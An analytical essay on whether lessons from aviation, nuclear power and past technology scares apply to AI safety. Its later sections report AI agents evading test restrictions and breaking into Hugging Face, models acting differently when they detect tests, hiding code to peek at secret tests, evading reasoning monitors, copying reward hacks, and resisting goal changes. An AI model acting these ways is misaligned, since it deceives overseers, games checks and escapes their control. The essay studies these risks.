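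The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor failed, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control, according to a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Engineers normally relied on several backups, which they expected to fail together less than once in a billion hours, but with MCAS the failure of a single sensor could bring down the aircraft.

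The approval process was supposed to catch this. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The House committee counted this conflict of interest among five main causes of the disaster, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The others were commercial pressure from a new Airbus, faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment at Boeing, and the company's influence over how the FAA supervised it. One of the assumptions was that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would cope if it went wrong. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and the company did not tell the FAA.

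### An estimate of 15 crashes

A MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond to the fault. In December it calculated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019).

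That is about one crash every three years. At the average death toll of the two crashes that happened, 15.4 crashes would kill about 2,700 people. If all 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for the full 45 years, they would fly about 650 million hours, and the crash rate would be about 24 per billion hours, compared with the target of one per billion. Few aircraft last that long, so the true rate was even further above the target.

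The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Its administrator later told Congress that the agency had believed the emergency order was enough, according to Aerospace America. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA was among the last to act.

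The estimate was probably too low. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying during the roughly four months between the two crashes. At the rate the FAA had calculated, the chance of another crash in that time was 1% or 2%, even without the emergency order. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate also depended on how pilots would react. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency expected 99 of 100 crews to respond correctly within ten seconds. If it had expected 90 of 100 to do so, it would have assumed ten times as many failures, and the same calculation would have predicted about 154 crashes.

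### The repairs and what they suggest for AI

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ. The aircraft returned to service in late 2020. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Experts at the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk assessments. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

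These reforms followed the usual pattern in aviation. Investigators found the cause, the manufacturer corrected the design, and the law changed. The reforms came after 346 deaths, in an industry with long experience and a regulator that employs thousands of people.

An AI evaluator would depend on the developer even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. The developer holds the model, the records of its training and the results of earlier tests. If it leaves something out, the evaluator may never know to ask for it. Penalties for false statements, which Anthropic supports, would discourage lying but not wishful thinking. The Boeing engineers who trusted pilots to cope could have been sincere.

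Software is easier to test independently than an aircraft. An evaluator who can run the model can check its behavior without relying on the developer's word, and can easily repeat a test a million times, while flight tests are slow and dangerous. Access to the model is therefore more useful than access to the paperwork. However, a model may also mislead its evaluator, which a 737 could not do to the FAA. Anthropic's list of serious incidents that companies would have to report includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls.

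A regulator's power to block a product also depends on the legal standard it must meet. A MAX crash would have killed more than 50 people, enough to meet the leaked bill's standard for harm. But a lawyer for the manufacturer could have argued that the FAA's estimate of one crash every three years did not make a crash "imminent". If the FAA had needed to win that argument in court, grounding the MAX could have been even harder.

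### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain require one. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part. For MCAS, a very short version might have read:

- Claim: if the software activates by mistake, the aircraft will not crash.
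- Argument: the pilots will recognise the problem and correct it in time.
- Evidence: tests of how quickly ordinary crews respond.

Written this way, the argument obviously depends on the third line, so a reviewer would have asked to see the tests. Boeing's own simulator result would have counted against the argument.

An AI developer could argue that its model is safe because it is unable to cause a disaster, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not attempt one. The first argument is the easiest to test and worked well for early chatbots, but developers can't keep making it as models become more capable. The second depends on the safeguards working against a model that looks for ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did. The third requires knowing what a model would do in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents relied on what Mythos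 5 had said it believed, and the company withdrew that explanation two months later, so a safety case based on the same evidence would have been wrong.

Safety cases in general are also weakened by bias, because the people who write them usually want the product approved and tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. Paying an outsider to look for evidence against it would help. The risk reports that Anthropic wants to make compulsory, each with a published review by an evaluator, would be a step in this direction.

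### Risk thresholds

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, and a risk threshold defines "safe enough". The best-known threshold is aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It limits both how bad a failure can be and how often it can happen.

The leaked Anthropic draft defines the harm numerically, at more than 50 people or $1 billion, but describes its likelihood only with words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent". Two honest evaluators could agree that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster and still disagree about whether to block the model.

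Choosing a number would be much easier than showing that a model meets it. Suppose a government will accept one chance in 10,000 per year that a company's models cause a disaster. By the rule of three, confirming from experience that the risk is this low would take 30,000 years without a disaster. The company would have to calculate the risk instead, as engineers calculate the reliability of backups.

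Imagine that the company's models carry out a billion tasks a year and attempt something disastrous in one task out of a million. One monitor misses 1% of the attempts, and a second monitor misses 1% of what remains. If the monitors fail independently, the expected number of successful attempts is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year

or about one every ten years. That is a thousand times worse than the government's limit, even though each monitor catches 99% of the attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of the attempts that fool the first monitor would also fool the second for the same reason. The expected number rises to about one a year.

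Aviation engineers can take many of these figures from long service records, but for AI they would mostly be guesses. The rate of attempts changes with every model, as Anthropic found when it ran newer models through its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. How often monitors fail depends on how capable the model is. For biological weapons, the estimate also depends on how many people want to make one, which no test of a model can measure.

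Even so, writing down the figures can help show which assumption matters most and how wrong it would have to be to change the decision, as with the pilots' reactions in the FAA's analysis. A company could also set limits on things it can count, such as the share of planted attacks that its monitors miss. But these limits apply only to parts of the system, and adding them up would give a precise but unreliable probability of catastrophe. In December 2018, the FAA did not ground the aircraft even though it had much better information than an AI company would have.

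### Comparing technologies that differ

AI differs greatly from aircraft and reactors, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that comparisons can still be useful. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including both weapons and power. She found that most of them acknowledge the differences. AI is software that spreads easily and changes quickly, and private companies control it. No event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of its danger.

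Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful without close similarity. They can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new situation. They can provide warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Comparisons can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once considered something similar. A difference between the technologies can be informative too, if it explains why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other.

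The research closest to Amodei's proposals concerns safety regulation within one country, and it also draws on aviation, medicine and finance. Some researchers want AI developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require. Others suggest that private auditors check how a company is run while public officials test its dangerous models. Hatz describes these researchers as quite optimistic that existing methods can be adapted.

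That optimism deserves some caution. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who thought the comparison worthless would mostly be missing. She notes other limits, including that we have only one example of nuclear technology and can't see how it would have turned out under different policies.

Hatz's distinction is helpful for aircraft certification. The 737 MAX shows the dangers of delegated checks and optimistic assumptions, which also apply to AI even though a language model is nothing like an airliner. Copying the FAA as an institution would require a much closer match between AI and aviation, because FAA approvals depend on agreed tests, decades of service experience and products that change slowly. Hatz also suggests that AI may develop so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers have finished studying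 the previous one.

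## What past technologies can tell us about a new one

Past technologies can support almost any forecast about a new one, depending on which examples are chosen. Steam boiler explosions killed people throughout the nineteenth century, including more than 1,000 aboard the Mississippi steamboat Sultana in 1865, until inspections and common design rules made them rare. Airliners became safer in much the same way. Anyone who considers only these two examples will expect AI to become safer as people use it.

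Leaded petrol and asbestos give much less reason for optimism than aviation and nuclear power. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the lead additive, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Drivers kept using it for most of the century, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

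A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Inhaling the dust can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that has killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

One reason for the difference is that boiler explosions and plane crashes kill people at once and leave wreckage to examine. Asbestos usually causes cancer decades after someone breathes it in, and lead does a little harm to many people. Few victims could trace their illness to a product, which made it easier for manufacturers to deny the danger. The AI break-ins of 2026 fall somewhere in between, because each was over quickly but some went unnoticed for months.

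The answer also depends on what counts as a success. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, points out that airships fell out of use after the Hindenburg disaster, while cars still kill over a million people a year. Engineers made boilers, airliners and cars much safer per use, and people largely gave up airships, asbestos and leaded petrol. An optimist could count all six as successes because people eventually responded to the danger. If success means making a technology safer while people keep using it, only the first three count, and thousands of people died before each became safer.

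### Twenty technologies and no extinction

A longer list leaves less room for picking favourites. Suppose someone lists 20 dangerous technologies, from gunpowder to nuclear weapons, none of which ended humanity. A formula named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the rule of succession, turns this record into a probability for the next technology. If s out of n past cases ended in disaster, the chance of disaster in the next case is

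(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no disasters in 20 cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a disaster in the next case at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 15%.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Weighting each rate by its chance of producing a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives an average of

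∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no past cases, the formula gives 1/2, so the first dangerous technology would have had a 50% chance of ending humanity, which hardly anyone would have believed. Someone who started with an average guess of 1% and applied a standard generalisation of Laplace's method to the same history would get 1 in 120, or about 0.8%, instead of 4.5%.

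Both Laplace's rule and the rule of three also assume that every technology on the list carries the same risk. But a boiler can kill only the people near it, so humanity's survival of the steam age is no evidence about a technology that could kill everyone. The estimates change with the choice of technologies, even without new information about AI. If only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses belong on the list, Laplace's rule gives 25% and the exact upper bound is 78%. Adding 80 safer inventions, such as lifts and bicycles, to the original 20 lowers Laplace's estimate to about 1% and the upper bound to 3%.

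The main difficulty in choosing a reference class is that a broad class contains many cases that are mostly irrelevant, while a narrow one contains relevant cases but very few of them. An optimist may group AI with boilers, arguing that no AI failure could kill everyone. A pessimist may group it with nuclear weapons or put it in a class of its own. They have to agree on what AI could do before they can agree on which cases to count, and once they have done that, counting the cases adds little.

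### Looking back from a world that survived

If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. The record of past technologies therefore seems subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that survived and treating them as typical.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes disasters look rarer than they are. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 worlds like Earth:

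- In 500 worlds there is no eruption, and people survive in all of them.
- In the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive in 50 of them.

Of the 550 worlds with people left to study the past, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap, and if nobody could survive an eruption, none of the surviving worlds would have had one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should draw no confidence from history about the chance of an event that would certainly kill everyone. They call the disasters missing from the record the "anthropic shadow".

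Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument about particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collider could set off a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy the Earth. They found this very unlikely, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They prefer a calculation based on the ages of planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, the calculation puts the chance of such an event below one in a billion per year.

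Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk because two effects cancel out. Ćirković and colleagues are right that the records of surviving worlds contain unusually few disasters. But survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, because a world with frequent eruptions would probably not have lasted.

To see how, suppose the people in the volcano example know that they have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, but don't know whether the chance of an eruption in any period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. They look back over 11 periods and find one eruption.

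| Evidence | Which rate makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

Someone who ignored the danger of extinction and just counted eruptions would also get a factor of 72, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true one. History seems misleading to a reader who looks only at the second row of the table.

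Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but both know the same facts about what happened, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate. He also argues that 1,000 periods without an eruption that nobody could survive would justify concluding that such an eruption is very unlikely, just as 1,000 tails in a row would justify concluding that a coin is very unlikely to land heads.

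Thomas has the better argument, although he admits that one step will be controversial. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, and on some views the anthropic shadow still applies. The dispute matters more for volcanoes and asteroids, which have a record going back millions of years, than for technology. On Thomas's view, surviving 20 technologies is only as much evidence as 20 cases can provide, while on the opposing view it is no evidence about extinction risk. The record doesn't show that the next technology is safe on either view.

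Ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem because it comes from how people choose their examples. Thomas describes a man who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he seeks out ten people who follow it and have lived to 100. None of them has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence for the diet, since he chose them for being alive. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, he would have learned something. A list of technologies that people once feared and now use every day has the same flaw as his group of 100-year-olds.

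### The argument from past false alarms

Marc Andreessen relied on such a list in a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic", and that AI is the latest to do so. He cited Pessimists Archive, a project that collects such scares from the past. Others still appeal to history in this way, including Schlott (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

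Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives more relevant examples, because they concern the end of civilisation. After the First World War, when many people feared chemical weapons, a British prime minister wrongly predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote, also wrongly, that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war.

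But a disaster that did not happen may still have been a serious risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1979, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 62%. Morgenthau was wrong to be certain, but someone who had put the risk at 1% a year could still be right. Mueller jokes that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to say in ten years that they were "90 percent right". A decade without such a disaster would indeed be only weak evidence against a forecast of 10% or in favour of a forecast of zero.

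Some warnings also look mistaken because people acted on them. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in January 2000. They spent years fixing the software, little went wrong, and many people decided the fear had been foolish. Mueller himself quotes a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". That is a reason to hope people can control AI, provided they take the danger seriously.

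A few researchers have checked how many alleged false alarms were really false. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators or the public of overreacting to a danger to health or the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger did not exist. Four qualified:

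- a mass vaccination in the United States in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- American restrictions on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- fears of crop losses from a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight

About a third of the 88 dangers were real, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain.

The Scientific Alliance, a group in Cambridge, called this approach biased in an article for Cambridge Network. It objected that the definition left out alarms that governments never acted on, and that Hansen and Tickner had used their own judgement of what counted as high confidence. The first objection is fair. Hansen and Tickner excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some parents not to vaccinate their children, because no government had restricted the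 vaccine. That exclusion makes sense for a study of excessive regulation, but it means four in 88 is far too low an estimate of how often alarms are false.

The study still weakens the argument from false alarms. Its 88 cases came mostly from writers trying to show that people overreact, yet about a third of their examples turned out to be real dangers. Because the list began with alleged false alarms, it can't show what share of all warnings are correct, and nobody seems to have a representative sample of past warnings that could.

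The argument is much more convincing as a demand for evidence. People have often been wrong about new technologies, so a new fear should come with specific reasons to believe it. Andreessen admits that a panic does not rule out a real danger, and he asks those who fear extinction for a testable hypothesis and some way to tell when the danger is getting close.

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine the history of past alarms with evidence about a new one. Suppose that nine out of ten alarms about new technologies are false. Before looking at the details, one might give a new alarm a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. Now suppose there is evidence that is 20 times more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it is not. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. A history of false alarms lowers the starting probability, but good evidence can outweigh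 it. Even the original 10% would be a reason to investigate a danger that could kill everyone.

Some evidence about AI itself now supports one part of the case for worry, which is that developers can lose control of what their systems do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andreessen had written in 2023 that AI has no goals and that people control it, like any other technology. Whether or not the agents had goals, they worked towards a result that their makers had tried to prevent. This does not show that AI could wipe out humanity.

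In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that people should look at the record of those giving the warnings instead of the record of past technologies. He says the small group of experts who fear AI have been right for ten years, while the critics who called it hype have been repeatedly wrong. That is a good reason to trust the first group about how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can correctly predict that a machine will become powerful and still be wrong about what it will do. Bregman also chose his two groups after seeing how their predictions turned out, so he may have made the same mistake as people who collect past scares that proved foolish.

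Cappelen and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the optimists. They describe four ways humanity could survive: researchers never manage to build extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals give it no reason to destroy people, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Suppose an optimist gives each a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail would then be about 6%. To get the risk down to one in a million, the optimist would have to be about 97% confident in each.

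These percentages are guesses, and an optimist may not accept that humanity would be destroyed if all four failed. A pessimist also has to give reasons for thinking that AI could become so powerful. But optimists who do the exercise have to say which of the four they are relying on. LeCun relies mostly on the third, since he expects engineers to give AI safe objectives.

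## Whether advanced AI can be made safe by trial and error

LeCun expects engineers to find safe objectives for AI much as they found safe designs for turbojets, by building something, testing it and correcting whatever goes wrong. This worked for aircraft because five conditions mostly held:

- People survived the failures and could study them.
- An aircraft behaved the same way in a test as in service.
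- Designs changed slowly, so lessons from one aircraft applied to the next.
- Backups usually failed independently.
- Engineers knew enough physics to calculate many of the things they could not test.

There are reasons to doubt each of these for advanced AI, but some of the doubts have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Recoverable failures

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the first attempt to control a superhuman AI system must succeed. In *We Know What It Looks Like*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that "humanity only gets one real shot". While a system is too weak to stop its makers, they can retrain it or switch it off, and learn from each mistake. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it may prevent them from changing its goals,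 because almost any goal is harder to achieve after someone has replaced it. Engineers would have practised only on weaker systems, so their methods would have to work the first time they were used on one this strong.

The case for worry does not need a claim this strong. Suppose that AI causes 100 serious failures over the coming decades, and that each has a 1% chance of being final, meaning that humanity can't recover from it. If the failures are independent, the chance of surviving all 100 is

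0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

or about 37%. Almost every failure in this example is one that engineers could learn from, yet humanity probably doesn't survive them all.

The example keeps the chance at 1% throughout, and small changes to that assumption make a large difference:

| Chance that a failure is final | Chance of surviving 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower after each failure | 82% |
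| 1% at first, then 2% higher after each failure | 4% |

In the second row, people learn a little from each failure. In the third, AI capabilities grow faster than people learn, and the chance rises to about 7% by the hundredth failure. The break-ins of 2026 were far from final, so they are little help in choosing between the rows.

LeCun replies that people will build and test AI in stages. He argues that a system at the level of a rat or a cat can't take over the world, so engineers can safely learn from its failures and will have corrected many of them before anyone builds something as capable as a human. *Munk AI debate*, a critic's account of a 2023 debate in which LeCun took part, traces the disagreement to a technical question. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level system that stays subservient, while the critic thinks the same design would produce a system that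 pursues its own interests and disregards people's. If LeCun is right, the stages are for working out details. But the early stages might go well even if he is wrong, because a weak system has little to gain from resisting.

The main weakness of testing in stages is that a system that can't overpower its makers can't show what it would do if it could. Developers can partly get around this by giving a model a fake opportunity to break the rules and watching whether it takes it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of this kind, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public version's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

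That looks like successful trial and error, with about two months between the failure and the improved model. But in September, a few days after the launch, OpenAI updated its technical report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The improvement had not carried over reliably to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly had trouble keeping to authorised tasks and which OpenAI shelved later that month.

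### Honest tests

An aircraft does not detect when it is being inspected, but a car can be programmed to do so. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and found higher emissions than in the tests.

AI models have learned to recognise tests, though no one deliberately programmed them to. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra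 than in GPT-6 Astra. These counts may be too low, because GPT-6 Astra was sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how the model behaves, and a small experiment in November suggests that we can no longer safely assume it doesn't. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

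| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating rate by a factor of almost five. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but in some runs that had looked honest, it made false statements about the numbers in its own code. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

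Cheating can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

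Developers can make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating how a new model would have handled the work that employees gave to its coding agent. The simulated tasks look realistic because they are based on real ones. But a model rarely has the chance to do something disastrous in ordinary office work, so the simulation is best at predicting common and fairly minor problems.

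They can also monitor models in real use, where the models have no test to recognise. In some tests, though, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Monitors that see only a model's actions may remain effective for longer, since Forkast reports that they worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz, who is generally pessimistic, thinks that for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

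Tests of AI are still worth running, because they have exposed a great deal of bad behaviour. But a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Stable designs

The aviation industry keeps to familiar designs, a habit Downer calls design stability, so the lessons of one crash could apply to aircraft built decades later. AI models change much faster. METR tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

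If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, it grows to about 3.3 times its length in a year. At the current rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it grows to about 10 times its length in a year and nearly quadruples in the roughly seven months Anthropic took to discover Claude's January break-in. By the time a company understands a failure, it may be running much more capable models than the one that failed.

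These measurements are noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, close to Cotra's original prediction.

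Time horizons may also overstate what models can do outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, people have more time to learn from failures than METR's graph suggests.

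But slower progress would not make the designs stable, because each new model can behave differently in ways that have little to do with how long a task it can complete. Four days before writing about Fable 5.2, peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. That was true of Fable 5.1 but not of Fable 5.2.

Some lessons about how people should test AI apply to any model. Companies should check that a test has no internet connection, keep full records, and tell other teams about warning signs. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators similarly adopted procedures that worked at reactors of many designs. But a lesson about how a model itself will behave may be out of date within months.

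### Independent failures

Redundancy protects an aircraft only if its backups fail independently, and AI companies face the same problem when they use some AI agents to check or continue the work of others. The best evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), in which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and would reject correct code. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

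In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of the code each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

To see what this does to redundancy, suppose that a company has four agents work on the same problem and relies on at least one of them being honest. If each cheats 7% of the time and they act independently, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 problems:

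0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.000024

Now suppose the agents can see one another's work. The chance that at least one of them cheats without prompting is about 25%. If the system accepts that cheat and each of the other three then has a 94% chance of copying it, all four will cheat on about 21% of problems, almost 9,000 times as often as they would without contact.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons why cheats spread. Acceptance works like permission, and agents often mentioned it in their reasoning. A cheat's code also shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, even if the reviewer has rejected it. A company could therefore try removing rejected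 cheats from the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Other results are more encouraging. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after the same three rounds. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Cheating in the networks did not carry over to a new problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

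Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company might therefore recover some independence by mixing models from different developers, much as aircraft designers measure altitude in several ways. It would have to check which models resist copying, because this seems to depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

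The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Getting past a broken test is also much less serious than helping another AI system escape. But OpenAI's agents had already worked together on something more serious when they attacked Hugging Face. A safety plan that multiplies the failure rates of several agents needs evidence that the agents fail independently.

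### Understood mechanisms

If the first failure could be final, engineers need a way to predict it without a trial. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, faced this problem. Some worried that a nuclear explosion might get hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. According to *We Know What It Looks Like*, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of this was above 3 in a million.

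Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The reaction would keep going only if it produced heat faster than the hot gas lost it, and they knew enough about both to calculate that the losses would be greater. Predictions can be wrong even when the physics is well understood. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo produced an explosion about two and a half times as large as predicted because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. But the calculation about the atmosphere had at least identified what would have to be true for the disaster to happen.

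Nobody can make a comparable calculation about an AI model. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without choosing what each number does. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown rather than crafted". They quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. That is 33,000 to 83,000 times Compton's limit, but it is a personal judgement that no measurement of a model could confirm or refute.

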